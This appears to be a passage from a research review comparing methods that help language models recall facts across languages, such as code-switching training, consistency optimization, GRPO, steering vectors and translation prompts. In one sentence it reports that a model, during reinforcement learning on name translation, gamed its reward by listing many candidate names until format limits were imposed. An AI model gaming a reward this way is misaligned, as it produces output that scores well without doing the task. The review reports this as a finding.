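Part of the improvement may come from learning how to phrase an answer. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference, scores on Natural Questions rose by one to four points. They attribute the small gains to how rarely the model earned a reward under this rule. A check of 200 answers found none that their more lenient grader had wrongly accepted, so the larger gains with that grader are probably not due to grading errors.

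### From English to other languages

The experiments on filler text, priming, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning all used English questions. Nothing in the filler or priming mechanisms depends on English, so both could also work in Korean or Swahili. How much they would recover is harder to predict. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, less capable models gained more from reasoning, so the gains might be larger in a model's weaker languages. But a model may invent more facts in those languages.

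*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) directly compares reasoning in two languages, using 938 questions about Korean culture and their English translations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Korean, direct | Korean, reasoning | English, direct | English, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6 | 34.0 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
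| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 15.3 |

With reasoning, HCX SEED and Qwen gained most in their weaker language, and Ko and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly reduces cross-lingual gaps. But the largest gain, HCX SEED's in English, came from attempting more questions. HCX SEED declined to answer 44.9% of the English questions without reasoning and only 0.6% with it, while the share of attempted answers it got right stayed at about 15.4%. Qwen's two-point gain in Korean is not explained by fewer refusals, but it amounts to only about 19 questions.

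Even Qwen's gain may be partly due to English. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes how reasoning models often begin by translating the question into English or Chinese, so turning reasoning on can amount to translating the question. Diskind and colleagues offer a better comparison. Accuracy rose on both of their tests even when they told the model to reason in the question's language.

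Filler text would allow a stricter test. If a model recalled more facts in Swahili after repeating a Swahili phrase for "Let me think", the gain could not come from an English translation in its reasoning, because the reasoning would contain only that phrase. Asking the models trained by Ma and Hewitt or Yang and colleagues the same questions in Swahili would show whether better recall in English carries over to a language that the training left out.

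## Can fine-tuning improve access without teaching the answers?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can raise accuracy in Swahili by teaching the model facts in Swahili. Researchers can make this explanation for a gain less likely by testing the model on facts, languages and answer formats absent from training. In the broadest comparison so far, reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on questions without answer options by 6 to 9 points, even in languages left out of training. In at least one of the two models tested, most of that gain came from questions the model had previously answered incoherently.

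### Ruling out that training taught the facts

Suppose researchers train a model on 1,000 facts in Swahili and then ask about the same 1,000 facts. A better score would not show whether the model could already have recalled them. Four changes between training and test help, but each leaves another explanation open:

| What changes | Example | What training could still teach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The facts | Train on where Chopin died, test on where Oscar Wilde died | That "Paris" is often the right answer |
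| The relation | Train on places of death, test on capitals | How to write city names in Swahili |
| The language | Train in Arabic, test in Persian | The facts, if they carry over between languages |
| The answer format | Train on multiple choice, test without options | The facts, if the test repeats them |

Comparing training methods on the same facts also helps distinguish improved access from newly learned answers. If a method that shows the model the right answers improves it less than one that only scores the model's own answers, newly learned facts are unlikely to explain the difference.

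### Training on text that switches language

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They found that models translate well between European languages but struggle to use knowledge from one language in another, which they call a crosslingual knowledge barrier. In one test, they translated each exam question and each of its answer options into randomly chosen languages, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%.

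Part of that drop comes from models' tendency to avoid an option in a different language from the rest, which has little to do with knowledge. They scored lowest when only the correct option was in another language, and higher than on all-English questions when only a wrong option was.

Chua and colleagues also wrote a quiz of 300 multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter characters and spells, with each question entirely in one language. Fine-tuning on English text about Harry Potter raised the English scores, but scores in the other languages remained lower.

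They then fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text that switched between English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, sometimes every few words and sometimes every sentence. Each passage appeared only once, so the models never saw a sentence next to its translation. A keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in the text. Quiz scores still rose in all five languages and in 11 others, including Bengali and Amharic.

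Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on text that mixed languages raised its score on the exam questions from 51.0% to 54.5%, with five solved English examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the same text in English lowered the score slightly, so the language switching itself seems to have helped. But the test also switches languages, from the English examples to a question in another language, and the model may just have got used to switching.

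English quiz scores also rose, just as Lu and colleagues' recall vector had raised English accuracy. Chua and colleagues mention research on the cognitive benefits of bilingualism in people but don't settle why the scores rose. Models trained on the English version did worse on the quiz, so more text alone can't explain the rise. Perhaps the training made the models better at choosing between options. The spell questions ask what type of spell something is, and more than 30 of the 143 spells have a type in their name, such as the Bat-Bogey Hex, so a model can get these right without knowing the books. On the exam questions, English accuracy barely changed.

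In later work, training on text that switches between languages (code-switching) brings a model's internal representations closer together more reliably than it transfers facts. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on mixed English, Dutch and Chinese text. Vectors for matching sentences moved closer together, especially between languages with different scripts, and stayed closer after further training on text in one language at a time. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports more consistent answers from an older model, XLM-R, after similar training. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), however, code-switching helped English-Dutch models but not English-Chinese ones.

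Gaber and colleagues found that code-switching barely helped with their invented facts. Seeing a fact once in the other language had between −1.2% and 2.2% of the effect of seeing it once in the language of the question, depending on the amount of code-switching, compared with 0.9% without any. They kept the invented facts out of the mixed text, as Chua and colleagues did with Harry Potter, but they trained small models from scratch. Chua and colleagues started with models that were already proficient in the languages, so their training may have improved the use of existing links between them.

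### Training two languages to agree

Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO) trains a model to rank the same answers in the same order in two languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, start with a question and a list of candidate answers in both languages. They don't need to know which candidate is right. When every candidate has one exact translation, the target is

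$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,\rho(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ gives the model's probabilities before training, $x$ is the question, $y$ is a candidate answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ are their translations. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much the other language counts. Training then moves the model's scores towards the logarithm of this target.

With invented probabilities for the capital of Canada and $\beta = 1$, the calculation looks like this:

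| Candidate | English before | Chinese before | Product | Target in both languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 72% |
| Toronto | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 27% |
| Montreal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1% |

The Chinese answer changes from Toronto to Ottawa, while the probability of Ottawa in English falls from 80% to 72%. If the model had given a wrong answer a high probability in English, the Chinese answer would have moved towards that wrong answer.

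DCO can raise accuracy because models tend to be more confident when they are right. On translated exam questions, the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers averaged 0.41 when correct and 0.98 when wrong, so the language with the right answer usually has more influence on the product. Liu, Qi and colleagues calculate that a model matching the target exactly would score 77.0%, compared with 72.5% for the untrained model in English.

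They also tested DCO on BMLAMA, Qi and colleagues' set of factual questions, pairing English with one other language at a time. The table shows the averages, with consistency measured by RankC.

| Model | Consistency | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.9 → 57.3 | 62.7 → 69.0 | 38.6 → 52.8 | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.2 → 58.9 | 68.3 → 69.9 | 38.3 → 55.3 | 57% |
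| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 → 56.6 | 61.2 → 68.4 | 35.8 → 53.4 | 69% |

These are large gains for a method that never uses the correct answers, but they are gains in choosing from a list.

Greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. When Liu, Qi and colleagues paired English with Swahili and weighted them equally, accuracy rose 2.3 points in Swahili but fell 4.8 in English. Giving Swahili more weight raised consistency slightly more, but English accuracy fell 11.7 points and Swahili accuracy barely improved. Giving English more weight worked best, raising Swahili accuracy 4.2 points while English held steady, although consistency rose least.

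To test whether the benefits carry over to other subjects, researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 high-school microeconomics questions. Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points on anatomy and 12.4 on college mathematics. Microeconomics questions can't have taught the model anatomy and are just as unlikely to have improved its recall of college mathematics, so the larger gain in mathematics suggests that the model got better at picking an answer letter in those languages.

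### English answers as the teacher

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give answers in other languages that match its English ones. The model writes 30 answers to each question in every language, and the English answer that agrees best with the other English ones becomes the reference. In each other language, the answer closest to the reference becomes the preferred answer and the furthest becomes the rejected one. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

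CM-Align was developed for maths, programming and following instructions. On maths, the English answer it chose as a reference was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% for an English answer picked at random. Average accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B over ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1%, close to the 65.8% reached when references were chosen using the correct answers. English rose from 71.6% to 78.4%, since the method also trains English answers to match the reference.

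Agreement may be a worse guide for facts. When Yang and colleagues' models got a question wrong in English, the most common answer was usually also wrong. CM-Align would train the model to give that answer in every language. It could also remove local facts that a model gets right only in the local language.

### One reward for twelve languages

von Rad and colleagues compared four training methods on PolyFact, their multiple-choice dataset in 12 languages. They used 56,324 facts for training and kept 2,039 for testing. Two models with 7 billion parameters took part: OLMo-2, trained mostly on English, and Qwen-2.5, which is more multilingual. Besides DCO and CM-Align, they tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right answers, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question.

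In their version of GRPO, one attempt consists of 12 answers, one in each language. The model makes eight attempts per fact, and each receives the reward

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + \mathbb{1}[\text{all 12 answers correct}]$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything that is not one of the options. The last term adds 1 if every answer is correct.

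Suppose the model has to say where a writer died, and the right option is London. Its eight attempts might look like this:

| Attempts | Right | Wrong option | Not an option | Reward | Compared with the average of 8.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 4.6 above |
| Two | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 0.1 above |
| Four | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 below |

Training raises the probability of the answers in the best attempts and lowers the probability of those in the worst. Answering "London" to a question in Spanish would not count as choosing one of the options, because the Spanish option is *Londres*.

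von Rad and colleagues argue that pooling the languages concentrates training on facts the model answers inconsistently between them. By their formula, though, what matters is whether the eight rewards differ. If the model always answered correctly in English and always chose a wrong option in Swahili, every attempt would earn the same reward and the fact would have no effect on training. The method needs a Swahili answer that is right at least some of the time, which suits a model that can already reach the fact occasionally. But with four options, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a recalled answer, so the method can also teach new facts.

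### Multiple choice against free recall

Von Rad and colleagues used KLAR to test whether the model could write the answer itself, without options, after seeing three solved examples. KLAR shares eight of its 20 relations with PolyFact, and 157 of its 2,619 facts were in the training data. The researchers removed overlapping items to keep the test fair. Ten of KLAR's 17 languages were not used in training.

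The table shows the starting scores in percent and each method's change in percentage points. The PolyFact column covers the nine languages with the most training text, including English.

| Model | Method | PolyFact, multiple choice | PolyFact, right in all 12 languages | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, unseen languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 | Before training | 46.7 | 1.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
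| | Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| | DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| | CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| | GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Before training | 54.2 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| | DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| | CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| | GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

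Supervised fine-tuning did best on multiple choice and DCO did best on consistency. For free recall, GRPO was best on Qwen and CM-Align was best on OLMo. OLMo is much stronger in English than in its other languages, which makes English a good reference for training the others. CM-Align raised OLMo's KLAR score from 22.5% to 50.2% in Spanish and from 40.4% to 62.5% in French, but only from 8.1% to 14.6% in Japanese.

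Learning the training facts is unlikely to explain these KLAR gains. Supervised fine-tuning showed the models the right answer to every training fact in all 12 languages, yet GRPO improved KLAR scores at least twice as much with a training set of at most 40,000 facts. GRPO also improved scores in languages it had not trained on. Qwen's Korean score rose from 24.7% to 48.1%, which accounts for more than a quarter of its average gain in those languages.

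GRPO raised OLMo's English score on KLAR from 62.9% to 73.8%, a gain of 10.9 points, compared with about 8 in the other six trained languages. The gap with English therefore grew in percentage points. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that training narrowed the spread between strong and weak languages, which for OLMo is true only of relative gains. For Qwen, the gap shrank in percentage points too. English gained 2.6 points, while the other six languages gained about 10.5 on average, or roughly a third of their original gap.

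### Why a better multiple-choice score can mislead

Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. To answer a PolyFact question, a model only has to assign *Londres* a higher probability than three other names, even if it would never have written *Londres* without seeing the options. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mostly shifts probability between answers a model can already reach. This could explain why DCO raised Qwen's multiple-choice score by 5.2 points but did not improve its free recall.

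DCO's benefits may also depend on training with similar questions. In experiments on BMLAMA by Liu, Qi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B gained 14.2 points in languages other than English. After training on PolyFact, Qwen2.5-7B gained only about two points on BMLAMA. The models and the number of languages differ, so this comparison is rough.

Multiple-choice questions can also contain shortcuts. In an early version of PolyFact, always picking the option that was most often the right answer to other questions scored 70.0%, compared with 25% by chance. Because the shortcut works in every language, a model that learned it would also have become more consistent across languages. von Rad and colleagues replaced the wrong options with names that are right answers elsewhere about equally often, which cut this strategy's score to 29.2%. Oji and colleagues guard against the same problem by comparing hard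 and random wrong options.

Consistency scores should be interpreted with similar care. DCO raised the share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages from 1.7% to 6.4%, but it also raised the share OLMo got wrong in all 12 from 1.5% to 4.1%. As in the Ottawa example, accuracy fell in English, from 75.6% to 71.9% on PolyFact, while accuracy in Russian rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Training can also harm abilities that the main test does not measure. On Global-MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, GRPO lowered Qwen's score by 2.1 points in languages with less training text, and CM-Align lowered it by 3.2. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in various languages. Training in one language often helped others, but it sometimes severely damaged other abilities in those languages.

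### What reinforcement learning changed in OLMo

von Rad and colleagues also looked at OLMo's wrong answers. Before training, the most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, a mixture of languages or the word "what". Fixing these answers accounted for most of GRPO's gain. Lu and colleagues had seen "WHAT" in the layers of a different model too.

The model may well have already known the facts behind the corrected answers, since GRPO had not trained on them. But the result is weak evidence that training helped the model recall facts stored in English when asked in Arabic or Spanish. Training could equally have taught it to give a short answer in the right language, which would also explain why its English answers improved.

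In some cases, though, training seems to have fixed an answer that was lost in the last layers. On the Spanish question where the untrained model favoured "London", *Londres* overtakes it after GRPO. These examples are not typical of Latin-script languages as a whole, where GRPO introduced nearly as many wrong-language answers as it fixed.

The training data may be part of the cause. Wikidata often lists people, companies and places under their English names even in other languages, so the reward could train the model to answer in English. Questions whose answers are proper names account for 76% of the newly wrong answers in French and 73% in Spanish.

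The researchers also looked for neurons that respond mainly to one language. After GRPO, the number assigned to English rose by 38%, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by 36% and 31%. They suggest that training made the model rely more on English as a shared backbone. However, their method always selects the most specialised 1% of neurons, so an increase for one language requires a decrease for others. They also did not test whether the change affects recall by switching these neurons off.

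### Why more parallel text made recall worse

If poor links between languages cause the failures, training on translations should help. Before some of the fine-tuning runs, von Rad and colleagues trained both models further on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly TED talks. Each training example contained the same passage in several languages, one after another.

This made free recall worse. OLMo lost 7.5 points in the trained KLAR languages and 5.0 in the unseen ones, while Qwen lost 8.8 and 12.0. Even in English, OLMo fell from 62.9% to 50.8% and Qwen from 75.8% to 56.5%. When GRPO was added afterwards, Qwen still scored 11 to 13 points lower than it did with GRPO alone.

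The format of the text probably explains much of the damage. A model that has just been trained on thousands of passages followed by their translations may continue a question with a translation instead of an answer. Von Rad and colleagues therefore attribute the damage to a disruption in how the models respond, not a loss of knowledge. OLMo's results support this. Its multiple-choice scores barely moved, and GRPO raised its English KLAR score back to 70.9%, close to the 73.8% it reached without the parallel text.

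Qwen's results are harder to explain this way, because its multiple-choice scores fell too, by 5.2 points in languages with plenty of text. Its representations may already have been well aligned, and the extra text may mainly have disturbed them. Swahili is an exception. Qwen scored 48.6% on the Swahili version of PolyFact after training on parallel text followed by supervised fine-tuning, eight points more than after fine-tuning alone. Parallel text may therefore still help a model with a language it handles poorly.

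### Training a model to find the right name

A model that knows an answer still has to give the answer's usual name in the other language. Film and song titles are difficult because the accepted title is often not a literal translation, so the model has to recall it. In *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this when translating sentences from English into ten languages.

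The model reasons first and then translates. A translation in the right format and of reasonable length earns 0.2, plus 1 if it contains any accepted form of the name listed in Wikidata. Without the limits on format and length, the model learned to get the reward by listing many possible names.

The researchers trained on 7,278 examples and tested on 49,606 that contained none of the same names. The table shows how often the translation contained an accepted name.

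| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 20.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 23.9% | 31.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples had almost no effect, as one would expect if learning some names doesn't help with others. Prompting the 8B model to identify the name and think about its translation added only 1.8 points. Rewarding overall translation quality instead of correct names made the translations more fluent but lowered accuracy on names to 18.9%.

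When the untrained 8B model had 128 attempts at each sentence, it produced about as many correct names as the trained one in most languages. Training seems mainly to have made the first attempt more likely to contain an answer the model could already produce, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments on English questions.

The gains also carried over between groups of languages. After training only on Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese, the 8B model improved from 25.9% to 33.2% in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish. Training on the second group raised its score in the first from 14.5% to 20.7%.

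However, some of the names in this last test may not have been new to the model. The model trained on the first group of languages scored 43.7% on those languages, compared with roughly 24% in the main experiment, so it probably trained on more data or on some of the test names. If it trained on test names, it could have learned to recognise a film from its Japanese title. It would still have had to recall the French title, because no reward in that run depended on French.

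## Which intervention recovers the most when they are compared fairly?

No study has tested all the interventions on the same model and facts. Within single studies, a large model did best when it made several attempts in languages it chose. In a small model, fine-tuning and solved examples in the prompt both beat steering vectors. Translating the question into English helped the large model a lot but did worse than steering in the small model, which often mistranslated it.

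### Why gains from different studies cannot be ranked

Two of the studies tested Llama-3.2-3B. Without any intervention, it answered 20.1% of Lu and colleagues' non-English prompts correctly, but it scored 65% when Liu and colleagues tested it on KLAR in 17 languages, including English. Liu and colleagues put three solved examples before every question and accepted any output that contained the answer. Lu and colleagues gave no examples, expected the answer as the next token, and used different facts.

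Steering gained 21 points in one study, and adding the English name gained seven in the other. But steering had far more errors to fix, some of which may have come from confusion about the task that three examples would have cleared up. As a share of all errors, the gains are much closer, at about 26% for steering and 20% for adding the English name.

The choice of languages matters just as much. In Diskind and colleagues' tests, going through English gained 28 points in Japanese and 6 in French, so a study can raise its average by including more languages like Japanese. The choice of facts can reverse the result. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that almost all its models answered Chinese and Korean questions better in the original language than in English translation. This was true even of Llama 3 models, which mostly replied in English to the original questions.

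Papers also report gains in different units. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of over 30% for the largest OLMo model, which is a relative gain equal to 13 points.

The share of the gap closed corrects for some of this. A 10-point gain would close about a quarter of the gap in Lu and colleagues' study, where English was 41 points ahead. The same gain would exceed the gap in Diskind and colleagues' ECLeKTic results, where English was only about seven points ahead. But the measure can't correct for easier facts or a more lenient answer format, so comparisons within one study deserve the most weight.

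### Steering against translation, fine-tuning and solved examples

Lu and colleagues compared their two vectors with translate-then-answer and with fine-tuning, using the same model and facts. For translation, they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to translate the sentence into English, then to complete it, and then to translate the answer back, with a separate prompt for each step. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40% of the facts, in all the languages, and used another 10% to choose the best version. The remaining half was the test set.

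The vectors consistently beat translation. Fine-tuning scored higher than the vectors overall, though the gap was smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Including five solved examples in the prompt also worked better than the vectors.

The vectors' headline gain of 19.04 points closes approximately this share of the gap:

$$\frac{19.04}{61.29 - 20.07} = \frac{19.04}{41.22} \approx 46\%$$

With the 21.15-point gain in the detailed results, the share is 51%. It differs widely between languages:

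| Language | Gap with English before steering | Gain from both vectors | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 58.9 | 39.4 | 67% |
| Japanese | 54.8 | 27.4 | 50% |
| Korean | 50.8 | 18.5 | 37% |
| French | 14.9 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Spanish | 25.1 | 16.6 | 66% |

The vectors closed about the same share of the gap in Chinese and Spanish, but Chinese gained more than twice as many points because its gap was larger. If Lu and colleagues had tested only French and Spanish, their average gain would have been about nine points.

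### Why translation failed in the small model

Lu and colleagues attribute the poor result for translation to errors that build up over the three steps. They give four examples, all from Chinese:

- The model translated the start of a sentence about how biologists classify frogs as "The frog is classified as a biological species". It then explained what a species is, and the final translation was Chinese for "a very different language".
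- A prompt about the original language of Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* became one about the language used in Notre Dame Cathedral. The model answered Latin instead of French.
- Māori became the "Moli language", and the model could not name its language family.
- For Hebrew, the model correctly answered "Afro-Asiatic" in English, but then translated the term too literally and missed the standard Chinese name.

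In the first two examples, the model never had to complete the original sentence, so they don't show whether it could recall the fact in English. Unfinished sentences are also awkward to translate, because the English version has to stop where the answer belongs. With a much larger model and the complete questions of ECLeKTic, Diskind and colleagues gained about nine points by going through English.

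An outside translator might well have outperformed the steering vectors. In the small models that Li and colleagues tested, Google Translate closed most of the gap with English, while the models' own translations closed much less of it. Lu and colleagues' result therefore shows that steering can beat a small model's own translations, but not that it beats translation in general.

### Kinds of facts left out of training

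Fine-tuning had an advantage in the main test because the training and test facts covered the same ten kinds. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to a question about colour is a colour word, and how to write the common colours in Korean. The vectors also came from those ten kinds of fact, but one vector can store much less of this detail than the weights of the whole model.

Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with some kinds of fact left out of training and averaged the results over three random splits. The vectors again clearly beat translation and were competitive with fine-tuning, so some of fine-tuning's lead in the main test may have come from learning what the answers looked like.

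These splits test new relations in the same five languages. They do not show whether the vectors would work in Swahili, which was not used to build them, or how well either method would work on obscure names.

### Why examples beat the vector made from them

The recall vector is an average of activations from prompts with five solved examples, so it compresses those examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that real examples do better because they carry information about the particular language and task. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because vectors built for one kind of fact did about as well as the general vector, and so did translation vectors built for one language. If the missing detail were the main problem, these more specific vectors should have done better. Perhaps any single vector loses too much, whereas the model can attend to real examples as it answers.

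Lu and colleagues also point out that users can't be expected to write five examples before looking up one fact. But a developer could store examples and add them automatically, though this would make the prompt longer. Because examples are easy to add and need no access to the model's activations, they are the most important baseline for a steering method to beat. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that examples don't recover everything the model knows, since adding the English name still helped when the prompt contained three examples.

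### Reasoning, translation and repeated attempts

Diskind and colleagues compared prompts and repeated attempts within one study. They report each language separately, so readers can calculate the gap with English before and after each intervention. The table shows percent accuracy on CLIKE.

| Method | English | Average of 12 other languages | Gain in other languages | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
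| Direct answer | 66.5 | 53.8 | | 12.7 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 72.6 | 60.4 | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| 13 attempts in the question's language | 72.1 | 63.4 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Translating into English and back | 66.5 | 66.8 | 13.0 | −0.3 |
| Model picks the language | 74.3 | 70.1 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| 13 attempts in languages picked by the fact's origin | 77.7 | 74.1 | 20.3 | 3.6 |

Reasoning in the question's language hardly changed the gap, because English improved by almost as much as the other languages. Translation removed the gap entirely, but that gap is measured against direct answers in English. When the model reasons in English about English questions, it scores 72.6%, about six points more than translation achieved in the other languages.

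These gaps are approximate because the languages were not tested on the same questions. Judging by the standard errors, there were about 1,800 questions in English, 450 in Bulgarian and fewer than 200 in Hindi. Bulgarian also started with a higher score than English. The gains are more reliable because the methods were compared on the same questions within each language.

Diskind and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual prompts work mainly because they change the language, rather than because of reasoning. These figures support that conclusion, although reasoning in the question's language still provides about 40% of the gain from letting the model pick a language. The change of language accounts for the other 60% or so.

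Repeated attempts use far more tokens than any of the single-attempt prompts when, as in Diskind and colleagues' count, the total includes every token the model reads or writes, even those used to select the final answer. On ECLeKTic, one attempt in a language chosen by the fact's origin scored 53.1%, compared with 50.6% for 13 attempts in the question's language. Having the model predict a few promising languages and try only those scored 54.8%, slightly above the 54.0% from trying every language. Choosing the languages well therefore seems to matter more than trying many of them.

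The gains may be smaller in models that reason by default, since a model that already translates the question in its reasoning would gain little from being told to do so. Diskind and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in reasoning to analyse its written output. In Piratla and colleagues' tests, apparently with reasoning on, translating into English barely helped the same model.

### Persona prompts, steering and preference tuning

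Manev compared three ways of making Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have more than one acceptable answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for example, was a citizen of both the Soviet Union and France. The experiment therefore tests control over which answer the model chooses, not whether the model can recover a fact it knows in English.

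The simplest intervention was a persona prompt, which instructs the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person who grew up and lives in the country concerned. Manev also tried steering vectors and preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a small set of added weights to favour the answer the model gives in the other language. One version used factual questions and another used questions about customs.

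Manev sampled the model's answers repeatedly and measured how far the English answers were from those in the other language, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}}$$

where $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two languages and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answer in common. Suppose the model names France as someone's country 20% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Spanish, and otherwise names Russia. The distance is then about 0.44.

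The table shows results for the set of facts that gave the most reliable effects, with about 25 test subjects per language. Lower values are better.

| Intervention | Bulgarian | German | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 |
| Persona prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 |
| Steering | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Tuning on facts | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 |
| Tuning on customs | 0.522 | 0.439 | 0.428 |

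The persona prompt did best in all three languages, though the differences between methods are small for so few subjects. None of the Spanish changes was statistically significant. Steering or tuning sometimes did better when the facts were selected in other ways, so this result alone doesn't show that prompting is clearly the best method.

The methods differ more clearly in their side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, steering changed the distance by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.003 for the persona prompt and 0.002 or less for tuning. Steering mostly moved the answers in the wrong direction, while the prompt moved them slightly in the right one.

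Manev also tested whether the effect carried over to customs, using 50 scenarios for each language, all written in English. In one, the model chooses between an early dinner and a late one, which is typical of Spain. The unmodified model chose the German, Spanish or Bulgarian custom 33% of the time, and the persona prompt raised this to 86%. Steering and tuning on facts had almost no effect.

This last comparison is biased toward prompting, because a model told to answer as a typical Spaniard is directly instructed which dinner time to choose, while the vectors and the tuned weights were derived from facts such as citizenship and religion. Still, prompting was the strongest method overall, and it needed no search for the right layer and strength.

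Manev concludes that inconsistency between languages comes partly from how the model selects among answers it already has. That is plausible for Spassky's citizenship, but it is less clear that a persona prompt would help a model that answers Toronto in Chinese and Ottawa in English. It would be easy to test this by telling the model to answer a Chinese question as a Canadian would, but Manev did not test prompts in other languages.

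### The interventions side by side

The table below gives one main result for each intervention. Gains are in percentage points and exclude English unless noted. The share of the gap closed is blank where there is no suitable English score, and approximate for Lu and colleagues and for Diskind and colleagues.

| Intervention | What it must be given | Model and test | Gain | Share of gap closed | Cost at use | Known damage |
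| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying English activations (Ravisankar and colleagues) | An English run with the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele in Italian | Net gain unknown; rescue rate 69% | | A second run | Not tested on correct answers |
| Two steering vectors (Lu and colleagues) | Solved questions to build and tune the vectors | Llama-3.2-3B, ten kinds of fact | 19 | 46% | Almost none | Translation vector alone lowers English by 2.4 points |
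| Replacing the last layers (Wang and colleagues) | 25 correctly answered facts per relation | LLaMA2-7B, KLAR | 4.7 | 43% | Almost none | Gap with English widened in BLOOM |
| Translating into English and back (Diskind and colleagues) | An instruction | Large model, CLIKE | 13 | About 100% | A longer response | Can lose local facts |
| Model picks the language (Diskind and colleagues) | An instruction | Large model, CLIKE | 16 | About 130% | A longer response | None reported |
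| Adding the English name (Liu and colleagues) | The correct English name | Llama-3.2-3B, KLAR | 7, including English | | A few tokens | None reported |
| Starting the reasoning with the original name (Bandarkar and colleagues) | The name in the fact's source language | Three reasoning models, ECLeKTic across scripts | 2 | | A few tokens | None reported |
| Reasoning in the question's language (Diskind and colleagues) | An instruction | Large model, CLIKE | 6.5 | About 50% | A longer response | Reasoning can contain invented facts |
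| 13 attempts in the question's language (Diskind and colleagues) | A way to select an answer | Large model, CLIKE | 10 | About 75% | 13 responses plus selection | Can discard a correct minority answer |
| Five translations in one prompt (Piratla and colleagues) | Correct translations | Five models, ECLeKTic | 4 to 12 | | A longer prompt | Large drop for GPT-5 between Hebrew and Indonesian |
| Training two languages to agree (Liu, Qi and colleagues) | Matching questions and candidate answers | Qwen2.5-14B, BMLAMA | 14 | 59% | None | Can lower English accuracy |
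| Reinforcement learning (von Rad and colleagues) | Multiple-choice questions with answers in 12 languages | Qwen-2.5 7B, KLAR in trained languages | 10.5 | About a third | None | About 2 points lost on a harder test in languages with less training text |
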